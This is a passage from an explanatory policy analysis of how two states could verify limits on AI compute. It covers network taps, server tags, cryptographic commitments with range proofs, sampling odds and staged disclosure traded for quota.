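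Each side would supply the parts of the device it relies on. Optical splitters, which divide the light in a cable, would let each side watch what the other's parts send, so the host could confirm that the inspector receives only hashes. Where both sides must rely on the same device, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend a simple, published design. The host would oversee manufacture and take some devices apart to look for hidden functions.

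The taps cover only the cables they are attached to, so the two sides would still need physical monitoring to rule out other connections. AI programs also don't always produce exactly the same output twice. Until developers solve that problem, inspectors will have to tolerate small differences, which makes the check less precise.

### Who controls the checking computer

The computer that re-runs the work has to process the host's private data. If the inspector supplies and operates it, the inspector can be sure which program is running and can examine the program to see whether it trains a model. If the host supplies it, the private data stays on the host's equipment, but the inspector has to rely more on indirect checks.

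| | Computer trusted by the inspector | Computer trusted by the host |
|---|---|---|
| What the inspector can establish | Which program ran, and what it did | Whether the records are consistent, and how large each job was |
| Main risk to the host | Methods or customer data may leak | Little beyond the agreed answer |
| Main risk to the inspector | The host may supply misleading code | The computer may give false results |

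Even without reading any code, an inspector could use job sizes to gain some confidence that no job was part of a large training run. A very long request to a chatbot takes up a few megabytes, while training has to carry the changed model from one step to the next. For a model with a trillion parameters, that is at least a terabyte, or hundreds of thousands of times as much data. Checking compliance with a rule about a model's contents, such as a ban on certain military abilities, would require more access.

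Baker and colleagues propose reducing the risk from an inspector's computer by dividing control of the facility. The inspector would secure the machines, while the host would guard the surrounding building, supervise the operators and restrict what information leaves. Researchers expect that physical isolation could limit leakage to kilobits per second for less than 1% of a data centre's cost. This would protect finished models far better than ideas. At 1 kilobit per second, stealing a trillion-parameter model would take about 250 years, but stealing a 100-kilobyte description of how to train one would take only 13 minutes.

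In the example, A's 1.2 million cost of moving to depth 3 came from a 30% chance that its training methods would leak. Suppose an inspector's computer with these precautions reduces that chance to 10%, and a host's computer reduces it to 5%. A's cost would fall to 0.4 million with the inspector's computer and to 0.2 million with the host's, which would match B's cost for that step. A would prefer the host's computer in its own data centres and the inspector's computer in B's. If the same rules must apply to both, A must decide whether the extra 0.2 million of protection is worth knowing less about B.

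The host and inspector could also each provide computers and compare the results, as *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* summarises an earlier version, in which an isolated copy of the host's system repeats the work exactly and a device controlled by the inspector makes a rougher check. This makes it harder for the host to falsify results but brings back some of the risk of leaks, since the inspector's device also handles private data.

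### What is ready

Baker and colleagues divide verification into six layers. They think that each could eventually verify compliance on its own, and that several together would compensate for one another's failures.

| Layer | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Limited versions on sale | Probably not secure against a determined state |
| Network taps | Prototypes | The most thorough versions need redesigned hardware |
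| Sensors for power, heat and similar signals | Research | Imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Could start soon | Depend on how many people know, and their loyalty |
| Interviews with staff | Could start soon | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | In use | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The chip-based layer would let inspectors see the most, but it requires trust in the chip's manufacturer. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that a protected chip proves its identity with secret numbers that the manufacturer builds in, and that the protection fails if those numbers leak. The US would be reluctant to rely on Huawei's assurances about its chips, and China would have the same doubts about Nvidia. Security flaws are also common, with Intel counting 55 discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the technology. Baker and colleagues calculate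 that replacing 4 million H100s with more secure chips would cost $120 billion.

Taps and sensors can be added to existing data centres. Cankaya and colleagues expect a few engineers could build a demonstration of their boundary device in a few months, with parts costing less than the engineers' time. Equipping whole countries would be a much larger job. Baker and colleagues think precise checks might need a tap or sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions. Power meters are weaker on their own. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that they put only a loose limit on undeclared work, partly because the energy per calculation varies with the chip, its software and its cooling.

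Governments could set up programmes to gather information from staff much sooner. Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI credited 287 people on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 on Gemini. Interviewers could stick to agreed questions to protect unrelated secrets. Baker and colleagues warn that this layer of verification will weaken as AI takes over more of the work.

The technical layers were still at the pilot stage in 2026. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the company's own pilot, which combines taps and re-running on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also describes tests by Lucid Computing on racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the protections and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies develop this technology, so they have an interest in presenting it as promising. Cankaya writes in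 *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that researchers have mostly agreed on the outline of a first system, which would combine devices added to existing data centres with a checking facility that can send out very little data.

Inspecting a national network of data centres is a much larger task than inspecting one rack. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that most methods needed years of research, and Harack and colleagues allowed five years for rules on data-centre computations. A treaty signed soon could rely on managed access to count chips but would have to leave most monitoring of workloads until later.

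### What shielding does to the exchange

The earlier examples assumed that managed access could reduce B's burden without hiding anything useful from inspectors. More realistically, inspectors would lose some useful information. Suppose covers, sampling and hidden serial numbers cut the burden of depth 2 to 0.25 million H100-equivalents for B and 0.05 million for A, but let B hide 0.35 million instead of 0.2 million.

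| Millions of H100-equivalents | Full access | Managed access |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to B | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Cost to A | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Transparency-cost gap | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Hidden compute still possible | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Hidden compute removed | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Most A can offer | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Least B will accept | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Room for a deal | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Managed access widens the range of workable payments from 0.6–0.7 million to 0.25–0.60 million. A can offer slightly less than under full access because it learns less, but B asks for much less. A can also misjudge B's fears by more without losing the deal. Under full access, the deal fails if B's cost is 17% higher than A thought, whereas under managed access B's cost could be more than double A's estimate and the deal would still work.

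Inspectors see less under managed access, but A may even end up safer because B also receives fewer chips. If the two sides settle halfway between their limits, full access gives B a quota of 2.65 million chips and a worst-case total of 2.85 million. Managed access gives B a quota of about 2.43 million and a worst-case total of about 2.78 million.

These results depend on how much the covers let B hide. If B could hide more than 0.6 million, managed access would leave less room for a deal than full access, and above 0.7 million it would leave none.

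### The objection that shielding protects cheating

A cover can hide a violation as easily as a trade secret, and a cheating host would ask for the same covers as an honest one. A therefore has reason to worry that B would ask for covers in the places where it was hiding a violation. In the example, managed access lets B hide an extra 0.15 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger.

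Random sampling limits that danger, because B cannot choose which cabinets inspectors open or which records they check. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes the same principle for workloads, where the inspector holds sealed records and tests a random subset. The inspector needs to catch a cheat in only one round of checks. But sampling can't find chips or records that never entered the declared system.

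The treaty can also put the burden of proof on the host. As in the chemical convention, B would have to offer other evidence for anything it covered. If inspectors still had doubts about a cabinet, they could assume it was full of the most powerful chips available and count those chips against B's quota. B could then keep a few secrets, but covering a whole hall would use up too much of its quota. Baker and colleagues add that a treaty could make refusal to cooperate a violation in itself.

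Most of what B could hide would be outside the declared sites. B could still hide 0.2 million of the 0.35 million even if inspectors saw everything they asked to see. *How to Catch a GPU* likewise considers monitoring inside declared facilities feasible and expects the search for hidden ones to fail first. Seven of the eight proposals the paper compares would send inspectors into data centres.

Managed access does make B's acceptance less informative. B would refuse 0.65 million for full access if it was hiding more than 0.25 million. It would accept about 0.43 million for managed access unless it was hiding more than about 0.53 million, and it could keep up to 0.35 million of that. If A's main fear is a stockpile of 0.3 million, it should insist on fuller access and offer more in return.

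Refusal, on the other hand, becomes more informative, because honest states have less reason to refuse. In the earlier example, a quarter of honest states refused inspection, and a refusal meant a one-in-two chance that the state was cheating. If managed access cut the share of honest states refusing to one in twenty, and the same cheats still refused, that chance would rise to five in six.

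## Checking a ceiling without revealing the total

Managed access can hide a data centre's suppliers, customers and methods, but inspectors who count its chips still learn how many it has. State B might accept a limit but want to keep its total secret. Suppose it has accepted inspection depth 2 in return for a limit of 2.65 million H100-equivalents, but holds only 2 million because it can't get enough memory to make more. To enforce the limit, State A needs to know only that B's total is no higher than 2.65 million. If A learned the exact total, it would also know that B is about a quarter below its limit and that export controls are working.

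Monitoring armies raises the same problem. In *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, Fetter and Garwin (1989) warned that close monitoring of troops could expose weaknesses and make a crisis less stable. They also thought governments might reject monitoring devices that revealed how few of their weapons were ready for use.

### One tag for each permitted server

Fetter and Garwin proposed issuing exactly as many tags as the treaty allowed weapons, and fixing one tag to each weapon. The limit then becomes a ban on untagged weapons. Without tags, inspectors might find 30 missiles at one site in January, 40 at another in June and 50 at a third in December, and be unable to tell whether the country had 120 missiles or was moving the same 50 around. With tags, a single untagged missile is evidence of a violation wherever inspectors find it.

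B could tag servers instead of single chips. If each server contains eight H100s, a limit of 2.65 million allows 331,250 tags. B needs 250,000 of them for the chips it has and can keep the other 81,250 in storage without telling anyone how many are left. A server with chips twice as powerful would need two tags. The tag must be on a part that is valuable and hard to swap. Fetter and Garwin point out that a tag on a tank's turret works, but one on its fender is useless because soldiers can unbolt the fender and reuse it to move one tank after another. In a server, the tag would go on the board that holds the chips.

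Suppose B secretly had 3 million H100-equivalents. It would need 375,000 tags, so about 12% of its servers would have none. Inspectors who checked 20 servers at random would have a 92% chance of finding at least one without a tag. The chance depends on the share of servers without tags, so the inspectors don't need to know B's total.

B could rush its unused tags to whichever site the inspectors chose. Fetter and Garwin suggest tags that stop working unless the host attaches them promptly, or that show how long they have been in place. The second kind would suit B better, because B will need its spare tags when it buys more chips. Inspectors could then count a tag as missing if B attached it after they announced their visit.

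Tags can also reveal the total by accident. If B used them in numerical order, A could estimate how many were in use from the serial numbers, as Allied statisticians did with German tanks. B can prevent this by using them in random order. Repeated sightings are harder to avoid. If inspectors record 2,000 of B's 250,000 servers at random one year and 2,000 the next, they should see about 16 servers twice. A could then estimate B's servers at 2,000 × 2,000 / 16 = 250,000, with a typical error of about 25%. As a remedy, Fetter and Garwin describe putting a sealed device or a neutral party between the tag and the inspector, who would learn that a tag was valid but not which tag it was.

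B might fear that the tags were spying devices. A could supply twice as many as B needed and let B take apart a randomly chosen half. Fetter and Garwin thought a few per cent of a weapon's price would be an acceptable cost for a tag. For a server with eight $30,000 chips, 2% of the chips' price would be $4,800.

Inspectors would rarely find an untagged server in plain view, because a host that was cheating would sooner delay or refuse the visit. A would then have to act on the refusal, which is more ambiguous evidence than an untagged server. The number of tags is less of an obstacle. In *Tags* (1990), Fetter and Garwin applied the method to a treaty covering more than 140,000 weapons in 21 countries. B alone would need more than twice as many tags, but its servers would stay in one place most of the time.

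### Tags that stay beside the servers

The owner of a server holding confidential models might not want a foreign device attached to it. Nuclear weapons laboratories had similar objections to tagging warheads. Around 1990, Sandia National Laboratories in the United States developed the "buddy tag", which stays near the weapon without touching it. In *Verification of Limits on Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE)*, the physicist Richard Garwin (1990) compared it to a driver's licence that the host must produce on request.

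DeLand, Glaser and colleagues (2017), in *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions*, built a modern prototype. An inspection would work as follows:

1. The inspectors name a site, and the host stops traffic in and out.
2. The host switches on the site's tags, whose motion sensors begin recording.
3. The inspectors arrive a day or two later and check that no tag has moved more than a metre.
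4. The host shows one tag for every weapon the inspectors find.

The sensor stops the host from bringing in tags after the announcement. Someone still has to watch the perimeter, because the host could take surplus weapons out.

In the basic version, each state declares its weapons and receives a tag for each one. DeLand and colleagues also mention a variant in which states agree on a limit without declaring how many weapons they have. For B, this variant would allow spare tags at any site, and inspectors would look only for sites with more servers than tags. But they would have to count every server at a site, whereas with attached tags they could check a few and leave. The buddy tag therefore intrudes less on each machine but reveals more about the total.

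### Adding up sealed numbers

Cryptography offers another way to hide the total. The idea is nearly as old as tagging. *Two techniques for verifying conventional reductions*, a 1989 article in Arms Control Today, paired tags with sealed "envelopes" of data. In Richard Garwin's version, every battalion would send the other side an encrypted list of its equipment each day. If inspectors picked a battalion, its government would hand over the readable list and the key, and the inspectors would check that encrypting the list with the key reproduced the file they had received. Lists for 60,000 weapons would take only about 6 megabytes. But both alliances would still have declared their totals openly.

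*Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) proposes using sealed inventories to confirm limits on warheads without tags. To keep the total secret as well, B needs a seal that lets A add up the numbers without opening them.

A cryptographic commitment is a sealed digital record that hides a value now and that nobody can alter before its owner opens it. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, gives the formulas for a type called a Pedersen commitment, and uses it to prove that a client's financial order is below a cap without revealing the amount. The same method would work for chips. If site *i* has *v*ᵢ chips, B picks a secret random number *r*ᵢ and publishes

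*C*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ*G* + *r*ᵢ*H*,

where *G* and *H* are fixed public points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure whose points can be added together. When A adds up the commitments from all the sites, it gets

*C* = *VG* + *RH*,

where *V* is B's total number of chips and *R* is the sum of the random numbers. A knows *C* but neither *V* nor *R*. If the limit is *L*, A can also calculate

*LG* − *C* = (*L* − *V*)*G* − *RH*,

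which is a commitment to B's unused allowance, *L* − *V*. B then supplies a range proof, a mathematical proof that a sealed number lies within a limit, to show that *L* − *V* is not negative.

As a small example, let *G* be 3 and *H* be 10, and keep only the remainder after dividing by 97. Suppose B has three sites and a limit of 20 chips.

| | Chips (secret) | Random number (secret) | Commitment (published) |
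|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 5 | 12 | 38 |
| Site 2 | 4 | 31 | 31 |
| Site 3 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| Sum | 15 | 51 | 70 |

For site 1, 5 × 3 + 12 × 10 = 135, which leaves a remainder of 38 when divided by 97. A adds the three published numbers and gets 70. The limit of 20 chips becomes 20 × 3 = 60, and 60 − 70 = −10, which equals 87 modulo 97. So 87 is a commitment to B's unused allowance of 5 chips.

The published sum of 70 doesn't reveal the total, because a total of 3 chips and a random number of 74 would give the same sum. But with numbers this small, B could find that pair too, and later claim to have only 3 chips. Real systems use curve points because nobody knows a practical way to find a second matching pair for them.

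To prove that the number sealed in 87 isn't negative, B can write it in binary, where five is 00101. B seals each digit separately and proves that each is a 0 or a 1 without revealing which. A multiplies the sealed digits by 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, adds them and checks that the result matches 87. If B had 22 chips, its unused allowance would be −2, which becomes 95 in this arithmetic. Five binary digits can't express anything above 31, so B could not produce the proof. B needs a similar proof for each site, because otherwise it could invent a site with −10 chips to lower its total.

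These proofs take little computing time or storage. Gopalakrishna measured 6.2 milliseconds to produce one for a 32-digit binary number and 1 millisecond to check it, on a single ordinary processor. Each proof is 608 bytes. Proofs about what an AI model has computed are far larger. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists a system for the language model Gemma 4 31B whose proofs are 4.4 to 7.9 megabytes.

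The two sides would also have reason to prefer different seals. Pedersen commitments suit B because they hide its numbers permanently, even from someone with unlimited computing power. But a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could let B open one to a false number. Seals made with hash functions, the other main type, suit A better because they are more resistant to that attack, although A can't simply add them up.

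### A prototype for warheads

The closest working system tracks nuclear warheads. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, give each warhead a "passport" of sealed entries. Each time a state moves or repairs one of its warheads, it sends the other state a new entry and a proof that the change obeys treaty rules, such as a maximum journey time. No one but the owner can tell which entries belong to the same warhead, so the system also hides the number of warheads. Their team showed an early version to the US State Department in 2023.

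The prototype's rules cover individual events, not the total, so a compute treaty would have to add the sum and the range proof. The prototype is also slow. Proving each entry takes about 37 minutes, so 10,000 events a day would keep about 260 of the test machines busy. Much of the delay comes from sealing every entry with both an American and a Russian hash function so that neither government has to trust the other's. The United States and China would probably want a similar arrangement.

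Perry and Zhukov could also rely on warhead databases that Washington and Moscow already keep accurate for their own safety. Kokotajlo warns that Beijing may not know where all its chips are, which suggests that China has no equivalent database and that B might seal the wrong number in good faith.

### Checking that the sealed numbers are true

A range proof shows that the counts B sealed add up to less than the limit, but not that the counts are accurate. Inspectors have to open some of the sealed counts and compare them with the chips on site. B must seal every count before it knows which sites the inspectors will visit. The timing of inspections should also be unpredictable. Richard Garwin recalls that when Congress capped American forces in Southeast Asia at the end of each month, personnel flew out of the region to meet the cap.

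The sampling formula for workload records also applies to sites. If 5% of the sites are false and inspectors open 45 at random, they have about a 90% chance (1 − 0.95^45) of finding at least one false site.

That works well only for a state with many sites. If B's 2 million H100-equivalents are in 20 large data centres and one count is false, inspectors have to open 18 of the 20 for a 90% chance of finding it, which would reveal almost everything. If the same chips are in 400 smaller sites, inspectors can open 45 and leave 355 sealed.

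B could also concentrate its false counts at a few sites. If four of the 400 sites each hid 50,000 chips, B would have an extra 200,000, but 45 random checks would find at least one of those sites only 36% of the time. A would do better to visit large sites more often. It can estimate their size from satellite images and power lines without seeing their sealed counts.

### What the opened sites give away

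Each site that B opens also helps A estimate the total. A can multiply the average count at the opened sites by the number of sites. If there are *n* sites, A opens *k* of them, and *s* is the standard deviation of the counts (a measure of how much the sites differ), the typical error is

*n* × *s* × √((1 − *k*/*n*) / *k*).

Suppose B's 400 sites average 5,000 chips, with a standard deviation also of 5,000, so they vary a lot in size. If A opened 45 of them, its estimate of B's total would have a typical error of 0.28 million chips, or a 95% margin of about 0.55 million either way. If the estimate came out at the true 2 million, A would put B's total between 1.45 million and 2.55 million. The top of that range is below the limit, so A would already know that B was short of chips.

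| Sites opened | Chance of finding at least one of 20 false sites | Typical error in A's estimate of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 0.62 million |
| 45 | 90% | 0.28 million |
| 100 | Over 99% | 0.17 million |
| 200 | Over 99% | 0.10 million |

The leak grows with time. If A opened 45 different sites each year and B's holdings did not change, the error would fall to 0.11 million after four years. In practice, B would add chips, making the older counts less useful.

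B could try to confuse A by sealing extra records for sites that don't exist, each with a count of zero. If B adds 1,200 empty records to its 400 real ones, the 20 falsified records make up only 1.25% of the total, and A has to open 183 records, four times as many as before, for the same 90% chance of finding one. After opening that many, A can estimate B's total with a typical error of about 0.37 million, compared with 0.28 million without the empty records, so B gains only a little secrecy.

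### Checking racks instead of sites

A better remedy is to check individual racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. If each rack holds 64 chips, B has 31,250 racks. If 5% of them are missing from the records, 45 random checks have the same 90% chance of finding an unrecorded rack. But 45 racks contain only 2,880 chips, or 0.14% of B's total, whereas 45 average sites contain 11%. Racks of the same model also hold the same number of chips, so inspectors who open one learn nothing about how many others there are.

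The number of records could still reveal the number of racks. To prevent this, B could always submit 50,000 sealed records, more than the roughly 41,400 racks its limit allows, and seal the unused ones at zero. If A opened records at random, it could estimate the total from the share that were empty. Inspectors should therefore start with a rack on the floor and ask B to open the matching record, so that B never has to open an empty one.

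To check a ceiling, A needs to look only for racks that have no record, because sealing a record for a rack that doesn't exist only uses up B's own allowance. Each record would include the number on the inspectors' seal for that rack so that B couldn't use one record for two racks. At the speeds Gopalakrishna reports, one processor could produce range proofs for all 50,000 records in about five minutes and check them in less than one minute.

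Inspectors would still see the halls they walked through. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, notes that people can remember anything they see, whereas the two sides can design software to keep only what the job requires. Managed access rules could limit inspectors to a single aisle, but they can't hide the building's power supply from satellites, so outsiders could still estimate B's total.

### Chips at undisclosed locations

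B may refuse to say where some chips are, especially military ones. Fetter and Garwin considered a similar problem with missile submarines, which depend on staying hidden. A could check that submarines were staying out of a forbidden zone by naming one of them a few times a year. The named submarine would have two days to surface outside the zone and switch on a transmitting tag. The delay would limit what A learned about its patrol route.

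B could do the same with servers, bringing any server A named to an agreed room within two days. Chips with built-in identities might not need to move. A would send a random number, the chip would sign it with a secret key, and A would check the signature. If B supplied the connection, as Fetter and Garwin suggest for electronic tags, A would learn that the chip was genuine but not where it was. B could add a delay to every answer so that A couldn't estimate the distance.

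Chips could also report how much they had been used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes an added processor that keeps a running total of a chip's calculations and erases its secrets if anyone tampers with it. B could seal the totals from all its chips, including those at secret sites, then add them and prove that it had stayed below a limit on use.

The same paper describes chips that slow down or stop unless an authority regularly renews their digital licences. If a treaty body issued only as many licences as the limit allowed, the licences would act as tags, and an unlicensed chip would be useless as well as illegal. B could hide how many licences it was using by renewing every licence, including the spares. But B would depend on a foreign body to keep its chips running, which Beijing would probably find harder to accept than inspection.

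These methods confirm only the chips that B chooses to report. B would still have a reason to report a secret site, because if A's satellites found it later, B could prove that its sealed records had included the site all along, as Philippe, Glaser and Felten propose for North Korea in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*. The methods also depend on the security of the chips, which is still weak against a determined state. Harack suggests having future chips seal records of their work for a jointly supervised data centre to check.

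### Chips that never enter the records

Neither tags nor sealed sums can find a data centre that B has not declared. Baker and colleagues treat searching for hidden data centres and checking declared ones as separate tasks. Tags do make hidden weapons more expensive, because a cheat can't test or repair them at declared sites and has to build a second, secret system. Hidden chips need power and staff, but much less testing and repair than missiles. The amount of hidden compute a treaty can tolerate is therefore a separate question.

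Sealed delivery records could make it harder to hide chips. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026) proposes a check for supply chains in which companies seal the quantities they receive and pass on. A range proof then shows that nobody has passed on more than they received, without revealing either figure. In a treaty, B's chip factories and importers could seal their delivery figures, and B would then prove that its installed and scrapped chips accounted for nearly all the chips delivered. This would catch a data centre operator who diverted chips without the government's knowledge, but it would miss unrecorded smuggled chips and a government that also falsified the factory's figures.

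### Why the weaker side benefits more

Hiding a total is useful only to a state that is below its limit. A holds 10 million H100-equivalents, which is its limit. If it sealed its count and proved that the total was no higher than 10 million, B would correctly assume that A was using its whole allowance. B has 2 million chips and a limit of 2.65 million, so a sealed count could hide how far it is below its limit.

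B's transparency cost at depth 2 is 0.6 million chips, of which about 0.2 million comes from its fear of exposing its weakness. If the sealed total removes three-quarters of that fear, B's cost falls to 0.45 million while A's stays at 0.1 million, so the gap narrows from 0.5 million to 0.35 million. This method lowers the cost almost entirely for the side with the higher one, whereas managed access lowers it for both. B still needs other protection for its suppliers and locations.

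The stronger side would also benefit somewhat, because American companies could seal their own counts and Washington could prove the national total without showing Google's competitors how many chips Google has.

A sealed total also reduces the lead that A can rely on. If B openly declared its 2 million chips, that lead would be 4.5 to 1. With a sealed total, A has to allow for B's full limit plus another 0.2 million of hidden compute, which reduces the lead to 3.5 to 1. A government that already plans for B to use its full allowance would lose nothing, but one that wants to know how quickly B is catching up would lose a useful figure and might offer less quota in return for inspection.

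A limit far enough above B's total to hide it also does little to restrain B. At the global growth rate, B would reach its limit in less than three months, and its total would then be as obvious as A's. If a memory shortage held B's growth to 20% a year, its total would stay hidden for about a year and a half.

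## Disclosure in stages

A sealed total stays secret only until State B nears its limit, and State A may want more proof than a sealed total can give. The two states could agree in advance on when B will open each part of its records and what A will give in return.

In the exchange so far, B lets inspectors count its chips and A raises B's quota by 0.65 million H100-equivalents. One of them has to go first. If B goes first, A could keep the information and withhold the quota, leaving B worse off by 0.6 million. If A goes first, B could install the extra chips and then turn the inspectors away. Dividing the exchange into smaller steps limits what either state can lose this way and lets each check that the other has kept its word before taking the next step.

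### Opening a country zone by zone

American and Soviet negotiators faced a version of this problem around 1960. Moscow would let inspectors watch it destroy weapons but not look for the weapons it kept, while Washington wouldn't disarm without knowing what remained. Louis Sohn, a Harvard law professor who sat on the guest editorial board of Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960), proposed opening each country at the pace at which it disarmed:

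1. Each country divides its territory into zones and declares how many weapons each zone contains, but not where they are.
2. At each stage of disarmament, the other side picks a zone at random.
3. The country reveals the exact location of every weapon in that zone, and inspectors search it while watching for weapons that leave or enter.
4. The zone stays open, and each later stage adds more zones, until the whole country is open when disarmament is complete.

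The United States included a version of this plan in the draft disarmament treaty it presented in Geneva in April 1962, but the two governments never agreed on such a treaty.

The plan works because a country doesn't know which zone comes next. Suppose it has ten zones and is cheating in five. Once the other side has picked three zones, there is a 92% chance that at least one is a zone with cheating, although seven zones are still closed. If the whole violation is in one zone, the chance is only 30%.

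For compute, zones of equal area would be a poor choice, because a few places may hold much of the total. B could instead draw the zones and let A pick. B would then have reason to spread its sensitive sites across the zones, since A might pick any of them first. One part of the plan would be easier for compute than for missiles, because a large data centre is harder to move out of a zone before a search.

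### A full declaration, opened in parts

Under Sohn's plan, a country names the locations of its weapons only after the other side has picked a zone, so it could adjust its account to fit what the other side seems to know. The cryptographic escrow that Philippe and colleagues designed for North Korea prevents this because the country seals a complete declaration at the start, possibly before negotiations begin, and opens it piece by piece.

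Earlier American plans had asked North Korea for a full list of its weapons and facilities. North Korea had reason to fear that the list would become a list of targets if the talks collapsed. The escrow would let its diplomats bring a short code that commits them to the whole list without revealing any of it.

The code comes from combining hashes in pairs. With four sites, the country hashes the record for each site, then hashes Sites 1 and 2 together and Sites 3 and 4 together, and then hashes the two results together. It publishes only the last hash. To reveal the record for Site 4, it gives the inspector that record, the hash for Site 3 and the combined hash for Sites 1 and 2. The inspector repeats the calculation and checks that the result matches the published hash. The inspector learns nothing about the other three sites, because each record includes a secret random number that prevents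 anyone from guessing the contents and checking the guess against the hash.

Philippe and colleagues tie these records to a map. They cover North Korea with a grid of 151,200 points about a mile apart and give each point its own record. Probably only 100 to 200 of the records would contain a site, and the rest would be marked empty. If American satellites spotted a suspicious building, Washington could send its coordinates, and North Korea would have to prove whether its declaration included a site at that point. If it did, both sides could wait for a later inspection, but if it didn't, inspectors would make a special visit. North Korea would therefore take a considerable risk by leaving a site out.

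The country can also disclose each record in stages. It can first reveal the facility's type and whether the facility is active, and keep the number of weapons sealed until just before inspectors arrive.

The method would work for a larger country, since the same grid over China would have about 8 million points, which an ordinary computer could seal within minutes. It would need changes for compute, because the North Korean plan assumes that the country freezes production and stops moving weapons between sites, whereas B would keep buying chips up to its quota. B would have to seal a new record for each delivery and pause transfers between sites around each inspection.

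The two sides would probably disagree about which records to open first. Random selection gives inspectors more confidence, but the inspected state may prefer to begin with sites that are less sensitive or that outsiders already know about. Suppose B has 20 data centres and has lied about four of them. If B chooses the first four to open, it can pick four it declared truthfully. A random selection of four would have a 62% chance of including at least one that B lied about.

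As a compromise, B could put its five most sensitive sites in a separate group, and inspectors could draw one site from that group and three from the other 15. They would have an 80% chance of finding a false record if all four false records were in the sensitive group and a 64% chance if all four were in the other group. B would still have to open one sensitive site early.

### A schedule in four steps

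Suppose A and B have already declared their sites and totals, as at inspection depth 1. A now pays the 0.65 million in instalments, each after B completes a step. A's own data centres go through the same steps. The division of the payment and burdens is invented, but the totals match the earlier examples.

| Step | What B does | Extra quota A then releases (millions) | Compute B could still hide (millions) |
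|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sealed inventory | Seals a record of the chips in every rack | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| 2. Random openings | Opens the records for 4 of its 20 data centres, drawn by lot, for inspectors to check | 0.15 | 0.7 |
| 3. On-site counts | Opens the other 16 | 0.40 | 0.2 |
| 4. Workload checks | Lets inspectors check what the chips are running | 0.05 | 0.2 |

A learns nothing from the sealed inventory alone, but the inventory makes the later steps more convincing, so A has reason to concede a little in exchange for it.

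B is most exposed when it has completed a step and A hasn't yet given what it owes in return, and A is most exposed just after giving it. The next table shows how each would fare if the other stopped at that moment.

| Millions of H100-equivalents | B's burden so far | Quota B has already received | B's loss if A doesn't pay | A's result if it pays and B then stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sealed inventory | 0 | 0 | 0 | Loses 0.05 |
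| 2. Random openings | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Gains 0.08 |
| 3. On-site counts | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Gains 0.10 |
| 4. Workload checks | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | Loses 0.15 |

A's result is the hidden compute that inspectors have ruled out, minus the quota A has given up and the burden of opening its own data centres. For step 4, the calculation assumes that each host supplies the computer that re-runs its work, which keeps A's burden for that step to 0.2 million, and it assigns no value to what A learns about B's workloads. A's gains at steps 2 and 3 would shrink over time if B barred the inspectors, because the counts would go out of date.

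B could lose at most 0.4 million, compared with 0.6 million if it opened everything before A paid. Dividing step 3 would reduce the risk further. If inspectors counted the remaining 16 data centres four at a time, and A released 0.1 million after each round, B would risk at most 0.1 million at any point before step 4, and 0.2 million at step 4.

That assumes each site reveals about as much as the one before. The first few may do most of the harm, since even a small sample of serial numbers can expose supply routes and national production. If the first four sites cost B 0.3 million, its risk at step 2 rises from 0.1 million to 0.25 million. A could bring that risk back down by paying 0.2 million for the sealed inventory, but it would then have paid before seeing any chips. Covering the serial numbers until step 3 would protect B without shifting the risk to A.

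Disclosure in stages narrows the transparency-cost gap only if the treaty fails early, because a completed schedule reveals as much as opening everything at once. After the random openings, B has borne a burden of 0.15 million and A of 0.02 million, a gap of 0.13 million instead of the 0.5 million that full on-site counts would produce. Stages offer this protection only when a partner stops partway through the schedule. If A cancelled quota it had already granted, B would also lose what it received for earlier steps.

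### Paying for the last step

In this schedule, only 0.05 million of quota is left for workload checks, which impose a burden of 0.2 million on B. B would do better to stop after the on-site counts, when it has received 0.6 million for a burden of 0.6 million. A might also prefer to stop there, because workload checks could expose its training methods. Without host-supplied computers to protect A, the checks would impose a burden of 1.2 million on it, more than B's burden from all of its own steps combined.

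A could hold back 0.2 million for the last step. That would leave 0.45 million for the first three, so B would be 0.15 million short until the workload checks began. Harack and colleagues expect such checks to take several years of serious effort to develop. B would have to trust A throughout that time, which is what the stages are supposed to avoid.

Adding quota would work only if A thought a view of B's workloads was worth at least 0.4 million, which is what the last step costs the two states between them even with protection. A government that only wants to limit the number of chips might reasonably decide that the view isn't worth that much.

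Future quota growth could provide the missing incentive. If the treaty let quotas rise by 20% a year, B's 2.6 million after step 3 would grow by 0.52 million in the next year. A could make part of each year's increase conditional on workload checks. B would then keep gaining quota for as long as the inspections continued, and there would be no final step after which either side had nothing left to gain by cooperating. This wouldn't suit a treaty that aims to stop growth altogether.

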